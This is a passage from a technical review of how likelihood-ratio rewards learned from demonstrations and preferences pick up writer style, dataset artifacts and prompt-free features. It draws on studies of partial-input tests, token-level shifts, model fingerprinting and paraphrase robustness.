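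In MultiNLI, which has about 400,000 examples spread more evenly over 380 workers, the same change made little difference. This fits the earlier calculation, in which pooling ten demonstrators weakened the reward for each one's style. But pooling does not remove habits that the writers share. MultiNLI's workers were hard to tell apart, with F1 scores below 0.5, yet a classifier could label more than half of their hypotheses without seeing the premises.

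### Objections to partial-input tests

*Auditing Failure Attribution* points out that a partial-input test shows that a clue exists, but not that a model with the full input uses it. To find out, researchers change the clue and see whether the model's answer changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with proposing such edits for NLI in 2022. *Auditing Failure Attribution* applies the idea to judges that look for the error in an AI agent's record of actions. It moves one clue within the record and leaves the error in place, so only the clue can explain a changed verdict.

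The test also reveals little about which clue is responsible, according to the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020). A score near chance does not prove that the data are clean. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this by hiding the label in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Suppose the premise contains A, B or C and the hypothesis contains 1, 2 or 3. A1, B2 and C3 mean entailment, and the other six combinations are split between the other two labels so that each code word occurs equally often with every label. A classifier that sees only one of the sentences can then only guess, but one that sees both can reach 100% accuracy without understanding either.

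Demonstrations can contain artifacts of this kind. If demonstrators always begin by repeating the question, a reader can see the habit only by comparing the response with its prompt.

Researchers still use hypothesis-only models despite these limits. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one during training to reduce a full model's dependence on artifacts.

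### Scoring a response without its prompt

For a reward, the counterpart of the hypothesis-only test is to score a response without its prompt. A likelihood ratio has an exact decomposition for this purpose. Let p(y) be the probability that a model gives response y, averaged over all prompts. Then

log π_ft(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = log p_ft(y)/p_ref(y) + [log π_ft(y|x)/p_ft(y) − log π_ref(y|x)/p_ref(y)]

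The first term is the same for every prompt. The bracket measures how much more closely fine-tuning has tied this response to this prompt.

Suppose half of all prompts are questions about the capital of the US and half are about the capital of France. Every answer is either Washington or Paris, and fine-tuning raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 90% for both questions. "Washington" is still the answer to half of all prompts, as it was before fine-tuning, so the prompt-free term is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The whole reward for the right city, ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41, depends on the prompt. If fine-tuning also raises the rate of "Certainly" from 20% to 60% for both questions, the reward for that word is ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, and all of it comes from the prompt-free term.

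In this example the prompt-free part of the reward is style and the prompt-related part is substance, but this is often not the case. Demonstrators may want every response to be honest or courteous, which makes the reward for those qualities prompt-free. Repeating the question is a habit, but its reward depends on the prompt. A large prompt-free part is therefore a warning sign that needs investigation.

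In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a large part of the score from explicit reward models does not depend on the prompt. They took response pairs that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on and replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset. On average, the gap between the two responses' scores stayed close to its original value. The training objective permits this because nearly every training pair contains different responses, so a model can widen the gaps by scoring the responses without using the prompt.

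To measure the prompt-free gap g for a pair, they chose the value for which

average over prompts of σ(gap under that prompt − g) = ½

where σ converts a gap into the probability of preferring the first response. After subtracting g, the reward has no overall preference until it sees a particular prompt. For example, if the gap is 2 under one prompt and 0 under another, and both prompts are equally likely, then g is 1 and the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1.

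Mao and colleagues checked the measure on a dataset in which 80% of the preferred responses were the longer ones. During ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly in favour of long responses. They then changed training to favour pairs with small prompt-free gaps. On ordinary preference data, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 72% to 82%. So at least part of what the reward had learned from responses alone was hurting its accuracy. They note that their split assumes the two parts add up, which may not hold for every reward model.

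This result can be compatible with *Poolwise* (2026), which keeps a response fixed and compares its score under the original prompt with its scores under other prompts. For some reward models, the response scored higher under the original prompt in 94 to 97% of cases, far more often than chance. A reward model may score relevant responses much higher than irrelevant ones, but two candidate responses to the same prompt are usually both relevant, so relevance adds little to the difference between their scores. Other properties, such as length, then decide the ranking.

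In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models choose among several solutions to each math problem, then hid or swapped the problem statement. In one setup, a single solution was right 24.8% of the time on average, and the reward model's choice from eight was right 35.2% of the time. Its choice was still right 32.2% of the time when the problem was hidden, but only 24.0% when the wrong problem was attached, which is no better than the average for a single solution.

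Xu and colleagues conclude that these models judge consistency more than they understand the question. Performance collapses when the models are given the wrong problem, which shows that they do read the problem when it is there. Performance drops only slightly when the problem is hidden, but this can also be explained without assuming a flaw in the models, because a written solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and often contains errors that are visible without the question. Removing the prompt is therefore a weaker test for long worked solutions than for one-sentence hypotheses.

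Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, reasoning that a response that serves the prompt's intent should reveal it. They used four responses per prompt from different sources, so that each source's habits would tend to average out. The decoder favoured an original response over a restyled version with the same facts 87.7% of the time. But between responses that people had preferred and rejected, it chose correctly only about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

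A response can therefore fit its prompt without being good. Lu and colleagues also found that a refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic by this measure while a dangerous answer looks relevant, and they switched the measure off in such cases. Adding the measure to ordinary preference training still raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%.

Sometimes the prompt asks for a style. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs four responses in different styles with four prompts, each written to call for one of those styles. A terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one goes with a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward that didn't depend on the prompt would rank the same response first all four times and be wrong three times.

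These experiments did not use likelihood ratios learned from demonstrations, but the method of Mao and colleagues would also apply to such ratios. The constant c(x) cancels from the difference in reward between two responses, so an experimenter can swap the prompt and see whether that difference changes.

### Regressing the reward on wanted and unwanted features

Removing the prompt does not reveal which properties of a response earn the reward. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, addressed this by labelling the properties and estimating what each is worth. They used a dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers" that a reward might pick up by accident. They then fitted

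reward = α(prompt) + sum of β(feature) over the features present + error

The coefficient β, which they call the feature imprint, estimates how many points a feature adds when the other listed features stay the same. They compared two explicit reward models, each with 435 million parameters, one of which was trained on this dataset and three others.

| Feature | Imprint without this dataset | Imprint with this dataset |
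|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

Training on the preferences made the reward depend more on harmlessness and less on eloquence. With an imprint of 0.81, eloquence alone would not make a harmful text score higher than a harmless one, though several spoilers together might. In 26% of pairs, the trained model still gave the higher score to the text that people had rejected. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the human choices, because GPT-4 Turbo often disagreed with the same choices.

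An imprint is a correlation, so if eloquent texts also tend to be more accurate, and accuracy is not on the list, the coefficient for eloquence includes some reward for accuracy. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that some labels depend on which model does the labelling, and that they have no systematic way to find spoilers nobody thought of. The regression also adds up separate effects, so it would miss a feature that matters only in combination with another. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* similarly criticizes methods that correct reward biases using simple linear correlations.

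The regression suits likelihood ratios because its α(prompt) term absorbs the constant c(x). The features should include length, since a ratio adds up one term per token. But the encouraging result for eloquence may not hold for likelihood ratios, because demonstrations include no eloquent texts that were rejected.

### Naming the model that wrote a text

The writers in these older studies were people. Developers now commonly use model-written text for training, and models turn out to have very recognisable habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected responses to the same prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier to name the source. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

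| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Much of what identifies each model is its word choice. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Paraphrasing would have changed many of these phrases, yet the classifier's accuracy hardly fell. Sun and colleagues infer that the models also differ in meaning, for example in how much detail they include. But a paraphrase may also preserve the order and structure of the original, so differences in meaning may not explain all of the 91.4% accuracy. The classifier was also trained on paraphrases, so the result shows that paraphrased text can still identify its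 model, but not that a reward learned from the original wording would respond to the differences that remain.

*Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers, which leave almost no room for style. Forty answers to requests such as "Name a color" are enough to identify one of 94 models 92.5% of the time. A preference for one colour over another is a habit of content that nobody intended to teach, and rewording cannot remove it.

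Fine-tuning passes these signatures on. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of one 7-billion-parameter base model, one on responses from a Llama model and the other on responses from a Gemma model. A classifier could tell the two copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time. Training two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues lowered the accuracy of telling them apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

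A likelihood-ratio reward is also a classifier of source, much like a discriminator that learns to recognise demonstrations. Given equal numbers of texts from a base model and its fine-tuned version, the best possible classifier attributes a text to the fine-tuned version whenever the log ratio is above zero. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to separate a base model's outputs from those of its instruction-trained version, and it was right 96.8% of the time. The log ratio would do at least as well. This accuracy doesn't measure how much of the ratio is style, since the instruction-trained version also gives more useful answers. But the experiment with two copies of one base model shows that what fine-tuning adds can include the source's style.

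### Demonstrations come with no wrong answers

Artifacts arise in demonstrations much as they do in NLI datasets. Writers work quickly, follow examples and repeat themselves, and a model can learn the resulting regularities. The analogy is less helpful for detecting and removing artifacts, because NLI datasets have labels, which demonstrations lack.

In NLI, a habit is a problem only if it predicts the label. If workers used "nobody" equally often in all three kinds of hypothesis, the word would give no clue to the label, which is why Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing artifacts across labels. Demonstrations have no labels to balance across, so a shared habit would still earn a reward even if it were spread evenly over topics.

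The training objectives differ too. An NLI model could predict the right label without using the artifact, but SFT trains a model to reproduce the writers' habits. Labels also provide a baseline for a partial-input test, such as 34.3% for SNLI. A reward of 3 computed without the prompt has no comparable baseline, and someone must decide which responses are good before checking whether the reward ranks them correctly.

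Researchers could do this with the approach of Geva and colleagues. They would ask several people or models to answer the same prompts, compute the likelihood ratio from some writers' answers, and keep the other writers' answers for testing. To pass, the ratio would have to rank a correct answer by an unfamiliar writer above an incorrect one in the familiar writers' style. Researchers would have to collect the incorrect answers separately.

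## Which tokens the ratio rewards

A log-likelihood ratio is a sum over tokens, so researchers can check whether the reward goes to openings and disclaimers or to facts and numbers. A classifier can identify the author of a text without showing which words it relied on. Early studies found that the reward went mostly to openings and disclaimers, but later experiments showed that some of these words strongly affect the rest of the answer.

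### Where fine-tuning changes the next word

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced the procedure that later studies copied. They had a fine-tuned chat model answer a prompt by taking the most probable token at each step. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and noted where it ranked the chat model's next token. They called the position unshifted if that token was the base model's first choice, marginal if it was second or third, and shifted if it was lower.

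Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the positions in answers from Llama-2-7b-chat were unshifted, and about 8% were shifted. The shifted tokens were often discourse markers, courtesies and disclaimers, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length were all unshifted. Lin and colleagues concluded that this training mainly teaches the style of an AI assistant and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

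Llama-2-7b-chat had also had preference training. But Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which were fine-tuned only on demonstrations (SFT), had similarly few shifted positions and many of the same shifted words, so the pattern also holds for demonstrations.

The differences were largest at the start of an answer. Once an answer begins with "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can continue it fluently. Li and colleagues likewise found in *Beyond Imitation* that their likelihood-ratio reward declined over a response.

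Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without training, by putting a general instruction and three fixed example answers in the base model's prompt. The examples affirmed the question, listed points in detail, and closed with a summary and safety warnings. With this prompt, base models with 7 and 70 billion parameters matched or surpassed their fine-tuned versions. This suggests that fine-tuning had added little beyond what three examples could convey. However, two of the six qualities they scored were clarity and engagement, so their evaluation partly rewarded style.

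In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to models trained to reason. They turned programming-contest problems into stories and had a 27-billion-parameter model write worked solutions based on records of a correct program's run. They trained models either by SFT on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

| Training | Base model's first choice | Second or third choice | Lower |
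|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT on worked solutions (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After SFT, the shifted words included "requested", "allowed", "sequence", "algorithm" and "grid". After reinforcement learning, they included "count", "sum", "configuration" and "operation". Zhang and colleagues infer that the model picked up the surface style of the training text along with the task during SFT, while reinforcement learning made narrower changes to its reasoning.

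The percentages show that SFT changed the model's choices at many more positions. The word lists are weaker evidence, since "algorithm" and "grid" could be part of a calculation just as "configuration" could. SFT also used about 114,000 solutions, half of them from a general mathematics collection, and a learning rate five times as high, so the amount of training, rather than the method, may explain part of the difference. The starting models had already been through instruction training, which may be why greetings and apologies are missing from both lists. A ratio with such a model as its reference would give little reward for a general assistant style.

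### Few tokens, large effects

The few tokens whose probabilities shift most can supply most of the reward. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and fine-tuning raised the probability of eight of them from 0.05 to 0.6. Each of the eight contributes ln 12, or about 2.5, for a total of about 20. If the other 92 contribute 0.1 each, they add only about 9, so 8% of the tokens supply more than two-thirds of the reward.

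Lin and colleagues' procedure also covers only the words that the fine-tuned model wrote, while a reward has to score worse answers too. Suppose the base model gives "Chihuahua", the correct breed, a probability of 0.90 and "Beagle" 0.02, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.95 and 0.005. "Chihuahua" is unshifted and its log-likelihood ratio is only 0.05, but the ratio for "Beagle" is −1.39. The procedure would miss this penalty, so the result doesn't imply that a likelihood-ratio reward is insensitive to facts.

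Changing a few tokens can also greatly affect the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an 8-billion-parameter model initially solved 41.2% of held-out problems. SFT raised this to 44.5%, while reinforcement learning, which shifted far fewer tokens, raised it to 52.2%.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, directly tested the effect of changed tokens. The team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The next-token probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. SFT changed more positions, spread over the whole response. The team then had the base model write solutions, replacing a small fraction of its tokens with choices from a trained model. As the number of replacements rose, the base model's accuracy approached the trained model's.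 Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices removed the accuracy gain from training.

The word alone did not predict where the two models would differ. They differed at some common function words such as "the", which they treated almost identically in most other places. They mostly agreed at numerals and operators. One explanation is that the trained model chooses different steps, but both models write out a given step in much the same way.

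Words that look stylistic can have the same kind of effect. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) had a large base model write an answer and inserted a word from a small fine-tuned model wherever the base model was unsure how to continue. In one example, 43 students try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. Asked how many didn't make the cut, a 70-billion-parameter base model alone answered 21. With "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's" inserted, it worked through the problem and correctly answered 17.

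The inserted words made up about 10% of the text. On the task of joining the last letters of several words, a base model with 27 billion parameters scored 6.7% and a fine-tuned model with 2 billion scored 4.7%, but together they scored 86.0%. Some of this gain may come from getting the base model to answer at all, since Lin and colleagues observed that base models often repeat a question or invent new ones. Even so, the small model could not have supplied the solutions, because it could hardly do the task itself.

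Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, found something similar in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned from another model's written reasoning. They compared it with much smaller models that had no such training. The models disagreed most on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", usually at the start of a sentence. Disagreement had faded over the response for chat models, but here it dropped initially to about 20% of positions, then rose and stayed near 30%, though the difference in size may account for part of this. When the large model wrote only the sentence openings and a small model finished the sentences, the pair kept 86 to 100% of the large model's performance on mathematics and science problems.

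These results make it hard to tell from a token alone whether it reflects style or intent. The writers of worked solutions presumably want the working, which "So, let's" often introduces. But the ratio rewards the phrase as soon as it appears, even if the working that follows is wrong. The phrase can therefore help a model reach correct answers without reliably indicating which answers are correct.

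### Comparing the reward of one word with another's

It is hard to tell what the ratio rewards by directly comparing the total reward for facts with the total for phrasing, because potential-based shaping can move reward between tokens without changing the ranking of answers. The log ratios of the same token in the same context are easier to compare across models that share a reference.

*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for models that write chest X-ray reports. For each report, it records which training method gave the highest log ratio to medical words, such as "left lower lobe", and which gave the highest to all other words. On correct reports, ordinary DPO gave the highest ratio to medical words in only 14% of cases, and a medical variant called MMedPO did so in 27%. For the other words, DPO gave the highest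 ratio more often than any other method. On incorrect reports, DPO and MMedPO each rarely penalised the wrong medical words the most.

DPO therefore gave less weight to clinical content than other methods could. The 14% is a share of reports, so it doesn't measure how much of a report's reward came from medical words. These models learned from preferences, whereas a model trained only on demonstrations is never shown a rejected report that names the wrong lung. That might make its reward for medical words weaker still, but the experiment did not test this.

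### Scoring the whole vocabulary

*Diff Mining* (2026) takes another approach, which shows which tokens the ratio would favour out of all those a model could write. It averages the difference between a fine-tuned model's logits and its base model's over 1,000 passages of general web text. In any given context, this difference equals the log ratio up to a constant. For a model fine-tuned on material about baking cakes, the method picked out "cake" even on this general text. The reward for a topic can thus extend to places where the topic doesn't belong. "Cake" is content, but a demonstrator who wrote about cakes did not necessarily want them in other answers.

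In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Brian Christian and several colleagues developed a more controlled version called exhaustive token search. They pose a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and score every token in the vocabulary as a reply. They designed the method for explicit reward models. When they looked at language models' log probabilities instead, the lists were "messier", with words like "The" and "A" near the top.

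Log ratios have a worse problem, since junk tokens that neither model would write can get the highest scores. The weighting that Christian and colleagues used against this in their 2026 paper is the mixture-weighted log ratio:

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability under the reference model and q its probability under the other model. Some invented numbers show the effect:

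| Token | p | q | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk symbol | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 0.000003 |
| Rare but correct word | 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.013 |
| "Certainly" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The weighting removes the junk, but it also reverses the order of the other two tokens. It highlights changes that readers would notice in the models' output, which makes it useful for describing how two models differ. As a training reward, it would have the drawback of favouring common words, many of which are stylistic. The weighted ratio also no longer follows from the formula that makes a fine-tuned model optimal for its own log ratio. Junk tokens do less harm to the unweighted ratio in training than in a vocabulary search, because a model rarely samples them, though strong optimisation could still find them.

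### Recovering ten words about authority

To check that the weighted score detects what training taught, Christian and colleagues trained a known change into a model. They chose ten words from a psychological word list about authority: respect, authority, tradition, honor, obedience, permission, hierarchy, leadership, duty and compliance. They paired each word with 36 versions of questions about the greatest or best thing, then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the resulting 360 demonstrations for 50 passes. On nine versions it had not seen in training, the model always answered with one of the ten words.

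Christian and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring the difference between the original and the fine-tuned model. When they formatted the prompts as in training, four of the eight put all ten words in the top ten: the mixture-weighted score, a version weighted only by the fine-tuned model's probability, a log ratio that treated very small probabilities as equal, and a score based on another measure of divergence. The unweighted log ratio did not rank all ten that high. When the format differed from training, the two probability-weighted scores did best. The researchers preferred the mixture-weighted one because swapping the two models exactly reverses its ranking.

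This experiment is unusually relevant because it used demonstrations and a known target. It shows that a suitably weighted ratio can recover what demonstrations taught. But the demonstrations were single words, so they had no style to compete with the content. The ten words were both the wording and the entire content of the demonstrations, so the test cannot distinguish a reward for valuing authority from a reward for those ten words.

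### "Freedom", "Love" and bold type

Christian and colleagues next used the weighted score to compare two model families. They treated Meta's Llama as if someone had produced it by fine-tuning Google's Gemma, and asked what reward that training would have used. Of the 85,517 tokens the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" scored highest as the greatest thing ever. The two lowest scores went to "Love" and to the double asterisk that marks bold type in Markdown. They repeated the comparison with larger Gemma models, keeping the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

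| Size of Gemma model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Double asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.504 | −0.386 | −0.506 |
| 9 billion | 0.830 | −0.620 | −0.007 |
| 27 billion | 1.294 | −0.644 | −0.001 |

With the smallest Gemma model, a formatting habit had a more negative score than "Love", and the scores alone don't show which is a habit and which is a value. With the larger Gemma models, the formatting difference almost disappeared while the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" widened, so the balance between substance and style can change a lot within a model family. Across all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion), "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens.

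The comparison is between two separately developed model families, not a model and its fine-tuned version, so it reflects every difference in how Meta and Google built their models, including the pre-training text. It does not show what demonstrations would add to either family. The method also cuts answers short. The second-highest token in all three comparisons was "That", which may open a sentence rather than answer the question, and the third was the fragment "Un".

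### How long a base model's values last

The difference between "Freedom" and "Love" is part of a broader pattern. Psychologists distinguish agency, which concerns individual goals such as success and ability, from communion, which concerns relationships such as friendship and family. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading explicit reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma, with 54 versions of the questions about the best and worst things. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed for the worst thing. The log probabilities of the underlying language models followed the same pattern even before instruction training, which suggests that it comes from pre-training.

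To test whether preference data could remove the difference, they trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then persisted. With other data, they needed roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. A gap remained in two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though that training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, leaned further towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not make them match the others.

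So an explicit reward model can have preferences that come from neither the intent nor the style of the people who supplied its training data. A likelihood ratio doesn't reward a preference that fine-tuning leaves unchanged, but the base model could still influence the ratio indirectly, by affecting what the fine-tuned model learns from the demonstrations. These experiments don't test that influence, because they trained explicit reward models on preference data. Testing it would require fine-tuning several base models on the same demonstrations and comparing their ratios.

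### One wrong number in a worked answer

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues illustrate their reward with a single arithmetic problem. Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of a week and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and she works 45 hours. In the correct answer, her overtime pay is 5 × 1.2 × 10 = $60 and her total pay is $460. Li and colleagues edited this answer to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, which gives $110 for overtime and a total of $510. They coloured each token by its reward, which is the log ratio of the token's probability under an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT to its probability under a copy saved halfway through SFT.

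The first "2" in the wrong "2.2" received a low reward. The later steps in the wrong answer, which follow correctly from the mistake, scored lower than the matching steps in the correct answer. The number 5, for the overtime hours, received a relatively high reward even though the answer did not include the step 45 − 40. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward can assign credit to individual steps.

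The example shows that a ratio learned from demonstrations can respond to an error in content while the style stays almost the same. It is a small instance of the penalty in the Chihuahua example, where a wrong word loses reward even though the right one gains little. But the error was easy to spot without arithmetic, because both the question and the preceding sentence of the answer give the multiplier as 1.2. A model that had only become better at copying numbers would also give "2.2" a low reward. As printed, the wrong answer also has an extra 5 in the phrase "the remaining 5 hours", so the two answers differ in more than the mistake and its consequences.

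One chosen example also cannot show how often the reward catches errors, or whether it responds more strongly to errors than to phrasing. That would require taking answers to many problems, changing a number in one copy of each answer and only the wording in another, and comparing their total scores. There is reason to expect the wording to matter. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* shows mathematically that training on preferences can lower the implicit reward of an answer that is similar in meaning to a preferred one but shares few of its tokens.

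## Tests with reworded answers

A reward that tracks intent should still rank a good answer above a bad one after someone has reworded both. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., ICLR 2026) uses this test to compare implicit reward models, whose reward is a likelihood ratio, with explicit ones. The two models in each pair started from the same language model and learned from the same preferences with the same loss, so only the way of computing the reward differed. The implicit models did worse on reworded answers, and in one experiment they got nearly all of them wrong, though they did better than the explicit models on some new subjects.

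### Agreeing in other words

The simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained on 80 prompts, always with an agreeing answer as the preferred one. Then they tested the rewards on these prompts and on 40 new ones, using both the original answers and reworded versions such as "My response would be certainly". The results are averages over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters:

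| Answers | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Reworded, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

A reward that had learned nothing about the new phrases would be right half the time. An accuracy of 2% means training reversed the ranking, so disagreement scored higher than agreement almost every time.

A coincidence of wording may partly explain the 2%. Two of the four disagreeing answers in the training data begin with "My", and so do both of the reworded agreeing answers. If training made "My" less likely as an opening, "My response would be certainly" would lose reward regardless of the words that followed "My". Other phrases might have given a very different figure, so the 2% is not an estimate of how implicit rewards treat paraphrases in general. But the explicit models ranked every pair correctly with the same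 wording.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat answers. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase 200 test pairs, reusing as little of the original wording as possible, and also translate the pairs into French and Spanish. They read 40 of the paraphrased answers and judged that 39 kept the original meaning.

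| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

On the paraphrases, the explicit reward was more accurate in all 18 comparisons (six models with three training runs each). But the implicit rewards were already 10.6 points behind on the original answers, and paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds, 6.7 points for the implicit rewards and 6.5 for the explicit ones. Translation lowered the explicit rewards' accuracy more than the implicit rewards'. Razin and colleagues think wording explains the gap on the original answers too, since the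 test answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. That may be right, but implicit models may also just learn less from 2,000 pairs.

Training on mathematics gave a much sharper contrast. After training on 1,000 pairs of solutions from RewardMATH, both kinds of reward were right on 97% of new pairs from the same dataset. On the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, the explicit rewards scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, about the same as guessing. Implicit models trained on chat scored 73.7% on the same pairs. One explanation is that the implicit models trained on mathematics had learned how RewardMATH's solutions are written. But the two datasets may differ in more than wording, so this test is less controlled than the paraphrase tests.

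The implicit rewards did better than the explicit rewards on code after either kind of training. After mathematics training, they scored 74.0%, against 60.4%. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this advantage to future work.

Two years earlier, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had also found that implicit rewards generalise less well. They trained three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset at a time and tested them on five others. On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of experiments, so neither kind had an advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit rewards' drop in accuracy was 3% on average and 7% at most. *RewardBench* (2024) likewise reports that models trained with DPO generalise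 poorly to popular preference test sets.

Lin, Seto and colleagues also changed the answers and the prompts separately. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one when the prompts stayed the same but the answers came from other models, and when training used summaries of Reddit posts but testing used summaries of news articles. The switch from Reddit to news may have altered the wording more than the task, since a news summary is much closer to a Reddit summary than computer code is to chat. That could explain why this result seems to conflict with the good results on new subjects.

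The difference also affected further training. Lin, Seto and colleagues used each reward to label new answers for two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. In comparisons with GPT-4 that correct for length, the model's win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

### Recognising a good answer without being able to write one

One proposed explanation for the gap is that implicit reward models might have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, because they reward an answer by making it more probable. An explicit model only has to recognise good answers.

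Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank correct answers above wrong ones even if the model will almost never write the correct ones. The reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, and a very unlikely answer can become several times more likely and still be very unlikely. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to three in a billion and leaves the probabilities of the wrong answers unchanged. With β equal to 1, the correct answer's reward rises by ln 3, or about 1.10, which is enough to rank it above the wrong ones. In general, an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin of δ even if the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

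They confirmed this with a puzzle about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Each prompt described a network of ten points, the preferred answer was a valid route, and the rejected answer was an invalid one. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 such pairs. The implicit reward was then right on 99.3% of new pairs and the explicit reward on 98.0%. But when the researchers had the implicit model write one route for each network, none was valid.

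This experiment also shows that a likelihood-ratio reward can track substance. Valid and invalid routes were all lists of the same ten numbers, so the reward could not rely on the habits of wording that partial-input tests expose. But the puzzle suits a reward that adds up token scores, because many errors are visible at a single step, where the next point has no link to the one before.

Razin and colleagues tested two more explanations for the gap on an 8-billion-parameter model. The first is that an implicit reward uses the model's internal state at every token, while an explicit reward normally uses only the last one. The gap remained when they trained explicit rewards on all the internal states. The second is that an implicit reward subtracts a reference model's log probability. The gap also remained when they trained implicit rewards without a reference model.

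Another method was to ask the language model whether an answer was correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After training, this method ranked the reworded agreeing and disagreeing answers perfectly. So a reward based on a token probability can generalise to new wording, as long as the token is a verdict on the answer and not part of it.

### How rewarding one word can penalise its synonym

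Razin and colleagues explain the gap by working out how one training step changes the reward of an answer not used in that step. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden representation h, and an output layer turns h into a logit for each possible next token. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. They assume that training changes only the output layer and leaves h fixed.

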